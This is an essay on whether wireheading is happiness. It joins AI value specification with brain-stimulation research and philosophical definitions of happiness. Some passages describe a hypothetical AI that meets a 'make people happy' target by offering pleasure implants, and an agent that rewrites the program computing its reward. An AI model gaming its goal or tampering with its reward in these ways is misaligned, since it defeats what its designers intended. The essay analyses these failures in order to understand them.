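# Is Wireheading Happiness? Specifying a Value Whose Boundaries Depend on Our Values

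## What wireheading is and why it tests happiness as a goal

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a person's reward or pleasure systems in place of the activities that normally engage them. The standard example is an electrode that delivers a steady current to the brain, though some writers also count drugs. A person who lives in that state is called a wirehead. Philosophers discuss wireheads because they bear on whether happiness is all that matters in a life. AI safety researchers discuss them because someone may one day give a powerful machine the goal of making people happy.

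Suppose a health ministry instructs an AI system to make the population happy and gives it hospitals, surgical robots and a budget. The system considers better housing, shorter working hours and more treatment for depression, all of which would help some people to some extent. It then offers every adult an implant that keeps the brain's pleasure systems active day and night, for life, with machines to feed and wash the patient. The people who accept lie in bed smiling. They tell any doctor who asks that they have never felt better, and none of them wants the implant removed. The ministry must decide whether the system has carried out the instruction.

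Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) contains a version of this case. In the section *Happiness*, available online as part of the AI Safety Book, Hendrycks warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness "might wirehead humanity". The reasoning draws on the psychologist Paul Bloom's calculation that, if the psychological present lasts about three seconds, a life of seventy years holds roughly half a billion waking moments. Work, marriage and health each affect some of those moments and are slow to change. An implant would raise happiness in all of them at once, which makes it the more straightforward plan for a system that only adds up happiness across moments.

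The wiki entry *Wireheading* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, adds a reason from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He describes pleasure as roughly what it feels like when the brain assesses that things are going well, and says that manipulating the chemistry behind that assessment is much easier than making things go well. The entry also notes that a badly designed system might wirehead people without their consent. The ministry's system in the example only offers the surgery, because forcing it on people would be so clearly wrong that it would obscure the question of whether the patients ended up happy.

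### The word and its two uses

Larry Niven's science fiction brought the idea of wireheading to a wide public. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, excerpted by AbeBooks, the detective Gil Hamilton finds his old friend Owen Jennison dead in a Los Angeles apartment, grinning in an armchair with a month's beard. A cord runs from the wall socket to a small black cylinder in the top of Jennison's head. The cylinder is a "droud", which Niven calls "a current addict's transformer", and Jennison has apparently starved while the current ran. Niven could draw on real experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

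Niven usually gets the credit for coining "wirehead" in this 1969 story, which certainly contains the concept, but the evidence for the word is shaky. In a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one contributor who had browsed through the novella reported finding only "current addiction" there, and "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973. Others claimed that William Burroughs had used the word in *Naked Lunch* in 1959, but they didn't quote a passage.

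AI researchers also apply "wireheading" to machines. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the clearer name "reward tampering" for an AI system interfering with the signal or process that scores it, for instance by rewriting the program that computes its reward. Reward tampering raises the machine's own score and need not make any human feel anything, whereas the ministry's system changes the patients and leaves its scoring alone.

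The Alignment Forum entry gives a narrow definition of human wireheading, close to the one above, and an expanded one that covers any method of maximising a good feeling "that fails to realize what we value". The expanded definition makes wireheading bad by stipulation, so nobody could sensibly ask whether the ministry's patients are living well. The narrow definition leaves that question open because it only describes what happens to a person.

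The same entry mentions evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct, so most of the methods now proposed might make a person want to continue the stimulation without making the person feel happy. It also argues that nothing seems to rule out a different method that does produce pleasure, and the thought experiment requires only that possibility. The ministry's patients really do feel wonderful, and they will not starve as Jennison did. If anything is wrong with their situation, neither fake pleasure nor early death can explain it.

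### A theory of what is good and an instruction to a machine

The patients pose a particular problem for hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist can value friendship and knowledge, but only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. The AI Safety Book's *What are three common interpretations of wellbeing?* describes two rival accounts. One is that a person's life goes well when their preferences are satisfied. The other is that it goes well when it contains certain goods, such as happiness, health, relationships and knowledge, which count regardless of what the person believes.

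In ordinary life these accounts are hard to tell apart. Someone with close friends usually enjoys their company, wants it, and has one of the goods on the list, so the friendship is good for them on all three accounts. Wireheading is a test because it supplies as much pleasure as a person can feel and takes away nearly everything that usually comes with it. If the patient's life is missing something important, then pleasure was never the only thing of value in other people's lives either. A hedonist may accept that nothing important is missing. The introductory site AISafety.info describes an AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps people full of heroin and leaves out much of what makes life worth living, but concedes in a footnote that some pure hedonists would disagree.

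Hedonism is a theory of what is good, which is true or false whether or not anyone acts on it, and its defenders can leave many questions undecided. A system carrying out an instruction, however, has to use it to rank the actions available, including actions that the person who wrote the instruction never imagined. The AI Safety Book describes one form such an instruction could take, a "wellbeing function" that assigns a number to every available action according to its effect on human wellbeing. Whoever builds it must decide how to weigh the pain of studying or exercise against later happiness, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to accept. Once the system acts, it has in effect settled these questions, whether well or badly.

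Because of the same gap, a theory can be right even if the matching instruction is a poor one. A convinced hedonist might still refuse to tell a machine to maximise pleasure, believing that nobody can measure it well enough.

Value specification is the work of stating, by definition, examples or procedure, what a system should bring about. For some goals it is easy. Everitt and colleagues use a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at time *t* is

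R(t) = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

Although anyone can check the count, they question the usual assumption that a designer can assign rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the intended task. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They are concerned with tampering, but the distinction also applies to the ministry. If its officials meant something richer than pleasure but wrote a target that pleasure alone could meet, the system has earned a high observed reward and a low intended one without tampering with its scoring.

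People don't agree on what to count when measuring happiness. This is one attraction of value learning, in which a system infers what it should bring about from human data rather than from a complete specification. The AI Safety Book describes a model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on written scenarios that human annotators had rated for pleasantness. The model then scored new scenarios. It gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a train hits one person and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone so that the train hits three. The book also shows a score of −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, a "challenge" that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had once suggested to a ten-year-old girl. These rankings are sensible, and nobody had to define wellbeing to get them. The book adds that such models still work only in specific domains.

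A child with a coin at a live socket is an easy case, but the smiling patient is a boundary case, where it is unclear or disputed whether a concept applies. Two people can agree about everything happening in the patient's brain and everything the patient reports, and still disagree about whether the patient is happy. Most concepts have boundary cases, and people get by, usually because they can decline to answer. But the ministry's system has to assign the implant some value to compare it with the housing programme.

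### Three questions

Whether the system has succeeded depends on three questions that writers on wireheading often run together:

- Is the wirehead happy?
- Is that happiness good?
- Should anything maximise it?

These questions require different kinds of evidence. Whether the wirehead is happy depends on facts about a brain and a mind, and on what "happy" means. Whether the happiness is good is an ethical question that a brain scan alone can't answer. Whether a person, a government or a machine should maximise happiness also depends on factors such as how accurately they can measure it and what they would sacrifice for it.

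A small change to Niven's story shows that someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the other two without contradicting himself. Suppose Hamilton finds Jennison alive in the armchair, with a machine that feeds him and keeps him clean. Hamilton looks at his friend's grin, talks to him for an hour, and concludes that the grin is sincere and that Jennison is happy, happier than he ever was in the asteroid belt. Hamilton can still think that this happiness is no good to Jennison, who used to mine rocks in space with friends who trusted him and now sits in a rented room with no possessions that mean anything to him. And Hamilton would not let a machine spread the same condition through the rest of the building.

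The Alignment Forum entry takes a similar position about a whole society. It describes a civilisation of wireheads, fed and maintained by robots, as a state of maximum happiness, and objects only that it would have no art, love or scientific discovery.

Believing that happiness is good also doesn't commit anyone to maximising it. The AI Safety Book proposes an "artificial conscience" for systems that have some other goal. The system estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a separate model lowers that estimate by a penalty, γ, whenever the action would push wellbeing below a threshold, τ. The system therefore takes wellbeing into account without maximising it. But it still matters whether the wirehead is happy. If the wellbeing model rates permanent stimulation as very pleasant, the implant keeps wellbeing well above the threshold, and a system with some other reason to keep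 people quiet in bed would incur no penalty for using it.

Even careful writers switch between the questions. The same section of the textbook first defines happiness as a subjective feeling of pleasure or enjoyment. By that definition the wirehead is happy, so the section treats wireheading as a reason to doubt that happiness is all we want, and it considers adding achievement, friendship and autonomy as separate goods. Its summary, though, suggests that "a broad conception of happiness or wellbeing" might be the right target once we better understand what it means to be happy. If that conception includes friendship and autonomy, the wirehead may no longer count as happy, even though only the meaning of "happiness" has changed.

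Hamilton could call his friend happy and still deplore his condition because he used "happy" for a feeling. Many people seem to mean more by the word. Someone who thinks the wirehead lacks nothing of value will readily call him happy, while someone who thinks he lacks almost everything will be inclined to say that he only feels pleasure, or that he is not really happy. For these speakers, whether the wirehead is happy seems to depend on whether his state is good. If so, the word cannot settle whether his state is good, because they must judge that before applying it. The ministry chose the word "happy" expecting it to specify the system's goal, but whether the implant counts as success may depend on a judgement about good lives that the instruction does not contain.

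## What brain stimulation does to people and animals

The ministry's patients feel wonderful by stipulation. Since the 1950s, researchers and surgeons have put electrodes into the reward systems of real animals and people, with more mixed results. Many subjects worked hard for the current, but fewer said it felt good. One of the most closely examined patients begged others to keep the control away from her.

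### Rats at the lever

The psychologist James Olds found the effect by accident while sending quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in the brain of a rat roaming an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then switched to a box with a lever that let the rat deliver the current to itself.

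Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, compared how often fifteen rats pressed a lever with the current switched on and with it off. The current increased pressing most when the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain. At some other sites it did nothing or seemed to punish the animal. In another early experiment, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of 76 electrode points and avoided the current at 11.

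The 1954 title uses the word "reinforcement", which means only that an animal repeats whatever produced the current. The description that stuck came from Olds's 1956 magazine article, "Pleasure centers in the brain". The numbers people usually quote also come from that article. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook illustration, credits it with the finding that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

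Olds's figures record a day and a night of pressing and include no deaths, but retellings go further. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes the rat pressing non-stop and no longer taking time to eat. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, David Pearce, who argues for engineering lifelong well-being, describes the stock image of a rat whose "enraptured frenzy" at the lever ends in death from self-neglect. The rat's rapture is an interpretation of its pressing. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the electrode experiments in an argument about happiness, but rats can't report whether they are enjoying themselves.

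### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in people's brains in about 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, and some kept the electrodes for years. Heath was especially interested in the septal region. He claimed that stimulating it could make depression, delusions and even "homicidal mania" go away, the journalist John Horgan reports in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*.

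In 1963 Heath published *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, about two patients who could stimulate their own brains. He concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The physiologist José Delgado describes one of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy, in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. The man said the current made him feel "good", as if he were close to an orgasm, but he never reached one and was often impatient and anxious. His rapid pressing seems to have been more an attempt to reach orgasm than a sign of bliss.

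Heath's best-known patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) report that septal stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. When B-19 controlled the stimulator himself, he protested each time the staff took it away and pleaded to use it a few more times.

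The experiment was meant to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* says the researchers showed him a pornographic film while he masturbated under stimulation, and later hired a 21-year-old sex worker to have sex with him. This was an abuse of a psychiatric patient, whatever consent form he signed. Heath later claimed that B-19 had stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman.

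The CIA is rumoured to have funded Heath's work. The blog Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports finding no reliable reference for this. However, The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath did test a "brainwashing" drug for the agency on animals and a prisoner.

B-19's case is weak evidence of pleasure. He seems to have both enjoyed the current and craved it, but we know his feelings mostly through investigators who wanted the stimulation to work, and he could not easily have disappointed them.

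### A patient who wanted the stimulator taken away

The closest real case to Niven's Jennison began as a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had placed an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which relays sensation to the rest of the brain. She controlled the current herself and soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the bursts did not bring her to orgasm.

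According to the passages that Mind Hacks quotes from the paper, at her worst the woman stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. In the last two years of the account, while using the device compulsively, she also had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank excessive amounts of water and was almost completely inactive.

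Portenoy and colleagues also found that while the current was on, the patient's pupils widened, her stress hormones rose, and the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation. Her verbal abilities got worse and her spatial abilities improved.

In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from her book on brain stimulation, the science writer Lone Frank writes that the stimulation felt so good that the woman ignored all other discomforts. The passages quoted from the paper describe erotic pleasure, but they also show that she was anxious and trying to stop. Her requests for help suggest that she did not prefer the stimulation to everything else in her life, at least when she was able to think about it, though anyone who looked only at her use of the dial would have concluded that she did.

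She may also have been unusually vulnerable. The blog post *Woman addicted to brain implant* (2009) mentions her history of heavy addiction to opioid painkillers and alcohol. If that is right, her case shows that someone can become addicted to brain stimulation, as Portenoy and colleagues concluded, but not that most people would.

### How Berridge separated wanting from liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists assumed that animals enjoy whatever they work for. Roy Wise had proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the pleasure of a reward. Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan mostly believed this too, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) he recounts how he came to give it up.

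He needed a way to measure pleasure that did not depend on how hard the animal worked, so he watched its reactions to taste, as parents do when feeding babies. Infants make relaxed, rhythmic mouth and tongue movements and lick their lips when given something sweet, but gape, shake their heads and flail their arms when given something bitter. Rats make some of the same movements, so an experimenter can give a rat a small taste of sugar and count its reactions, whether or not the rat would have worked for the sugar.

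Drugs that disrupted dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking, even though a rat without dopamine should have stopped enjoying sugar if Wise was right. Berridge, Venier and Robinson then destroyed the dopamine system with a toxin, a more drastic method reported in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). The rats no longer tried to eat, but they reacted to the taste of sugar just as normal rats do.

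The reverse experiment matters more for wireheading. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding, and the rats ate voraciously. If the stimulation had made them eat by making food more enjoyable, they should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and the stimulation even caused some of the movements rats normally make in response to unpleasant tastes.

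Rats will also press a lever for stimulation from electrodes like these. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate.

Berridge concluded that reward involves two separable processes, wanting and liking. Wanting is the pull towards a reward and is driven by dopamine. Liking is the pleasure taken in the reward and depends on a smaller, more fragile network of sites that he calls "hedonic hotspots". People usually like what they want, so the difference goes unnoticed. But a pulse of current that makes the lever more attractive will produce another press whether or not the rat enjoyed the last one. Pressing 5,000 times an hour therefore shows that a rat wants the current, but not that it likes it.

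These experiments also don't show that the rat *dislikes* the current. Berridge measured reactions to food, and a rat might enjoy the stimulation without finding sugar any tastier. Electrode sites also differ. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, recorded from monkey neurones that responded to food when the animals were hungry but not when they were full. The monkeys also stimulated themselves in that region, but less after they had eaten. There the current seems to substitute for food, and it may bring some of food's pleasure.

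The distinction between wanting and liking has held up fairly well in people. In studies that Berridge reviews, blocking dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but not of how much they liked them. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, did not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure.

Newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or use the internet. Those affected don't seem to get extra pleasure from these activities. The compulsions usually decline when doctors reduce or stop the drug.

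### Can a rat's face show pleasure?

Lip-licking is itself a proxy for the pleasure the experimenter wants to measure. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that the only reliable way to find out about it is to ask. An animal or a baby that can't answer may react without feeling anything. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about anger in dogs, arguing that they lack the concepts it requires.

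Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of anyone else's feelings, and that it is a double standard to demand proof of what rats feel while accepting what adults say they feel. He also distrusts these reports, because people often misreport why they chose something and paying attention to a pleasure can weaken it.

Berridge had tested his measure much earlier. People find sweetness more or less pleasant depending on how hungry they are, but someone who has just had lunch might give a low rating because they think they ought to be full. In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (1991), he looked for the same effect in rats, which presumably don't have such expectations. Hunger and satiety changed their facial reactions too. This makes it more likely that the reactions track something like human enjoyment, since a fixed reflex to sugar would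 not vary with the rat's last meal.

It doesn't show that the rat feels anything, and Berridge doesn't claim it does. He writes "liking" in quotation marks for a brain process that can occur with or without a conscious feeling. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, while those who saw angry faces did the opposite. None reported any change of mood. If positive reactions can go unfelt in people, a rat could score highly on "liking" and still feel nothing.

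The human drug studies support Berridge most strongly, because they used the spoken ratings that LeDoux asks for and still found that wanting and liking can vary separately. Neither facial expressions nor ratings are a very good measure, but they are likely to go wrong in different ways, so a result they share is harder to dismiss.

Brain stimulation can also make facial expressions harder to interpret. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who smiled when surgeons stimulated the region around the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The smile appeared only on the side of the face opposite the electrode. The patient also became euphoric, but the half smile alone might just as easily have been a muscle movement unrelated to mood.

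### The patient who asked to be a little happier

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation as a treatment. A battery under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes deep in the brain, and the doctor chooses the voltage. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published "How Happy Is Too Happy?", about a case that Frank recounts in Nautilus.

The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. The electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had worked well, and he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him at each setting to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

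| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At four volts he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At five volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control. The two men settled on three volts, which would also spare the battery.

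The next day the patient asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. Synofzik and his colleagues later wrote that doctors have no obligation to exceed an established therapeutic level because a patient wants it, any more than they let patients set their own pacemakers. They objected that nobody had shown that raising happiness in this way benefits the patient, while the equipment and surgery cost at least $70,000, but they didn't consider it necessarily unethical. The man went home at three volts, came to a few check-ups and then stopped coming.

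This is much better evidence of pleasure than lever pressing, because the man rated his happiness as he felt it, and his anxiety vanished at the same setting. It is also evidence that stronger stimulation doesn't always mean more pleasure, since one extra volt brought back most of the anxiety. But he spent only a short time at four volts. He was at three volts when he asked for more the next day, so he was asking for something he remembered, and his request is mainly evidence of wanting.

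*Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes another patient, a 28-year-old man, who fared worse at similar voltages. He became hypomanic, meaning abnormally elated and driven, under stimulation. His symptoms worsened at three volts or more and went away at one volt.

Stimulation can also make patients happy without relieving their symptoms. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose OCD had not improved but who suddenly felt very happy at one setting of her device. She asked him to leave it there, but he switched it off, saying his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy.

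### Relief, drive and lasting pleasure

Most psychiatric stimulation aims at something other than pleasure. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating area 25, a part of the cortex that is active when people are sad. In her first operation, in 2003, stimulation at the electrode's lowest contact had no effect, even at nine volts. Half a millimetre higher, at six volts, the patient reported a sudden great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when the team switched off the current. Other patients had similar moments, but the lasting improvement came over months and, on Frank's account in Nautilus, had nothing to do with euphoria. Mayberg compares it to taking a foot off the brake. One patient with a past drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that there was nothing to wait for.

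Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn, disagrees with Mayberg about what depression is. He thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, so he stimulates the reward system, at the medial forebrain bundle. Pearce singles out this tract as especially enjoyable to stimulate. If Pearce were right about people, Schläpfer's patients should be the closest medicine has come to producing wireheads. Schläpfer says he has never seen hypomania in them. When he sets the current too high, the worst reaction is a tingling, as if they'd had too much coffee.

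Stimulating other sites produces other feelings. *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* (Neuroskeptic, 2021) describes a severely depressed woman whose doctors, Katherine Scangos and colleagues, placed ten electrodes in her limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. Stimulation produced a wide variety of emotional responses. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a sensation like morphine, and he became fond of it.

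Electrodes have given people pleasure, sometimes a great deal of it. In the cases above, the pleasure lasted for minutes or came mixed with anxiety and compulsion. The benefits that lasted for months were relief from illness. There is therefore little evidence for Pearce's claim that stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls". An animal that keeps pressing still wants the stimulation but may no longer enjoy it, and Pearce acknowledges on his own page that dopamine may have more to do with wanting than with pleasure.

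In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that someone could go to great trouble to find a black-market brain surgeon and end up no happier, only desperate to keep the current running. Berridge's experiments support this possibility. Alexander also sees a problem for anyone who infers what is good for people from what they choose, since choices reflect wanting. A commenter objected that economists use "utility" only to represent a person's choices, not to measure pleasure, and Alexander accepted that he had conflated the two. His warning still applies to anyone who uses choices to measure happiness, since that measure would count the woman with the ulcerated finger as very happy.

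But a device that produces real pleasure is still possible, as the Alignment Forum entry argues. Alexander remarks that a person who pursued liking too far would differ from a wirehead only in where the probe was placed in the brain. Berridge's hotspots are small and fragile, which suggests that such a device would be hard to build. Some of the people in these experiments probably wanted the current far more than they enjoyed it, and for them "happy" was the wrong description. It is harder to reject that description for the man in Tübingen. If a surgeon could keep him at four volts for forty years, with his happiness at ten and his anxiety at zero, no finding about dopamine would settle whether he was living happily.

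## What "happiness" can mean, and what each meaning says of the wirehead

Whether the man in Tübingen would be happy at four volts depends partly on what "happy" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness, the question "What is happiness?" has no straightforward answer, because it is unclear what the person asking it wants to know. The entry distinguishes a descriptive sense of "happiness", which refers to a psychological state and leaves open whether that state is good, from an evaluative sense, in which calling a state or a life happy is partly a judgment that it is good.

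Philosophers who prefer the descriptive sense disagree about which psychological state "happiness" refers to. Like the disagreement between theories of wellbeing, this one rarely matters until someone considers a wirehead. The ministry's patients could at least tell a doctor how they felt. Suppose one of them, Oscar, has a stronger implant. He feels intense pleasure and no pain at every waking moment, but he has no projects and cannot reflect on his life.

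### Four descriptive senses

On the simplest view, a person is happy if their experience contains more pleasure than pain. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, uses the word this way and calls this use Benthamite, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. This is a view about what happiness is, while hedonism is a view about what is good for people, so someone can accept either without the other. Oscar has a great deal of pleasure and no pain, so on the Benthamite view he is about as happy as anyone could be.

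The philosopher Daniel Haybron holds instead that a person is happy if their overall emotional condition is good, so pleasant feelings aren't enough. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, mention people who mostly feel good and judge their lives satisfactory but are prone to break down in tears in a quiet moment. Earlier work suggests that ordinary speakers may call such people unhappy. Whether Oscar is happy therefore depends on what else the current does to him. Heath's patient B-19 reported relaxation and confidence along with his pleasure, while the woman with the thalamic electrode had erotic pleasure and attacks of anxiety. Oscar may be happy if he is like B-19, but he probably isn't if he is like the woman.

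According to life-satisfaction theories, a person is happy if they have a favourable attitude towards their life as a whole. *The Good in Happiness* (Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, 2014) names John Kekes among the defenders of this view. Oscar can't think about his life as a whole, so on this view he is neither happy nor dissatisfied. The patients who tell their doctors that they have never felt better come closer to being happy, but they too must approve of their lives as a whole, not just of how they feel at the time.

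Fred Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude. To be happy at a moment, he writes, is "to be taking more pleasure than displeasure in things at that moment". A person can take pleasure in the fact that the sun is out, for example, without having any special sensation. Oscar has the sensation, but on Feldman's account he is happy only if he also takes pleasure *in* something. That could be the sensation itself, and taking pleasure in it seems to require much less thought than assessing a life. If the current has left him unable to do even that, he has the sensation of pleasure without being happy.

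Psychologists usually combine several of these ideas. In their standard definition, a happy person has many pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones, and high satisfaction with life.

| Sense of "happy" | Is Oscar happy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasure than pain | Yes | He feels intense pleasure and no pain |
| Good emotional condition | Unclear | The current may lift his whole mood or only produce a sensation |
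| Satisfaction with life | No | He cannot form a view of his life |
| Pleasure as a favourable attitude | Probably | He can perhaps take pleasure in the sensation |
| Psychologists' combined definition | Only in part | He has the right feelings but no satisfaction with life |

Life satisfaction gives the only clear "no" in the table, but defining happiness this way wouldn't rule out all wireheading. Oscar fails the test only because his implant is so strong. A slightly weaker one that left him able to consider his life and approve of it would make him happy in this sense too. The test also excludes babies, who can't assess their lives either, though most people would say a baby can be happy.

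A few philosophers define happiness as getting what one wants. That definition is risky here because electrical brain stimulation can increase wanting without increasing liking. A patient who wanted only the next pulse, and always got it, would count as happy even if he had stopped enjoying it.

### Happiness as doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a definition precise enough to calculate with. A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. As it learns, it keeps an estimate, V, of the discounted reward still to come. Its happiness at any moment is

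happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward it has just received, and V(before) and V(after) are its estimates of future reward before and after that moment. If the result is positive the agent is happy, and if it is negative the agent is unhappy. In the standard setting this quantity is the temporal difference error, which learning algorithms use to correct their estimates.

Daswani and Leike divide it into two parts. "Payout" is the difference between the reward and what the agent expected to get just then. "Good news" is the change in what it expects from the future. Their example is Mary, a relaxed passenger on a budget airline, who receives a free drink just before the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a small positive payout, but the news about her future is terrible, so overall she is unhappy. If Mary had been terrified of flying and expected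 a crash, the announcement would have changed her expectations little, and the free drink would have made her happy.

Under this definition, a wirehead's happiness fades even if his reward stays at the maximum. Suppose Oscar's implant gives him the maximum reward of 10 at every moment, and γ is 0.5. At first he expects nothing, so V is 0. After each moment, he sets V to the reward he has just received plus half his old estimate. Because every moment is like the one before, V(before) and V(after) are equal when he calculates his happiness, which is therefore 10 + 0.5V − V, or 10 − 0.5V. As V rises from 0 towards 20, his happiness falls from 10 towards 0.

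| Moment | Oscar's estimate, V | Reward | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 10 | 1.25 |
| After many moments | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Oscar's reward stays at its maximum, but his happiness falls to zero as he comes to expect it. If the current then weakened for a moment and gave him a reward of 9, his happiness would be 9 + 10 − 20 = −1, so he would be unhappy even though his pleasure was close to its maximum.

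Daswani and Leike prove a general version of this result. An agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. It can still have lucky and unlucky moments, but they cancel out on average. Besides luck, the only source of happiness is pessimism, when the agent expects less than the world delivers.

They identify pleasure with reward and give several reasons for separating it from happiness. One is that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so the agent faces the same problem as before. But if happiness were simply reward, a large enough constant would turn a miserable agent into an ecstatic one.

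Another reason is that pleasure and happiness sometimes seem to diverge. In one case, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure but reduces quality of life in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is receiving the drug or a placebo. One morning, after her injection, she feels wonderful. She realises that she is probably receiving the drug, and this makes her unhappy despite the pleasure.

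Daswani and Leike began with four requirements that a definition of happiness should meet:

- *Scaling:* happiness should not change if someone multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds a constant. The definition meets this only in part. Once the agent has relearned its estimates, its happiness keeps the same sign but not the same size.
- *Subjectivity:* happiness should depend only on information the agent has. The definition meets this fully.
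- *Commensurability:* it should be possible to compare the happiness of different agents. The definition mostly fails here, since only the sign carries over from one agent to another. One agent can, however, apply its own expectations to another's experiences, much as people put themselves in someone else's shoes.
- *Agreement:* the definition should fit what people report. The evidence is inconclusive.

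The evidence comes from a smartphone game with 18,420 players. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a sure reward and a gamble, and every two or three rounds they reported how happy they were. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with these reports. A simpler model, which equates happiness with accumulated reward, did slightly better at 0.59. Daswani and Leike explain that the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so reward and surprise were nearly the same. The game therefore can't show whether happiness follows reward or surprise, and it does little to support the verdict on Oscar.

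The definition fits some other facts rather well. Many studies of lottery winners, accident victims and people who marry or divorce find that happiness tends to return to its earlier level, as it should under this definition if people learn to predict their new circumstances. But the definition doesn't explain why some people are consistently happier than others.

Daswani and Leike's definition may suit an emotion better than a happy life. They note that it nearly coincides with an earlier definition of *joy*. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) treats emotions as temporal difference processing, because both assess how much better or worse a situation has just become. This seems right for delight and disappointment. But most people would call a woman happy if she has loved her work for twenty years and expects to love it tomorrow, even though she scores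 zero under this definition on an ordinary morning.

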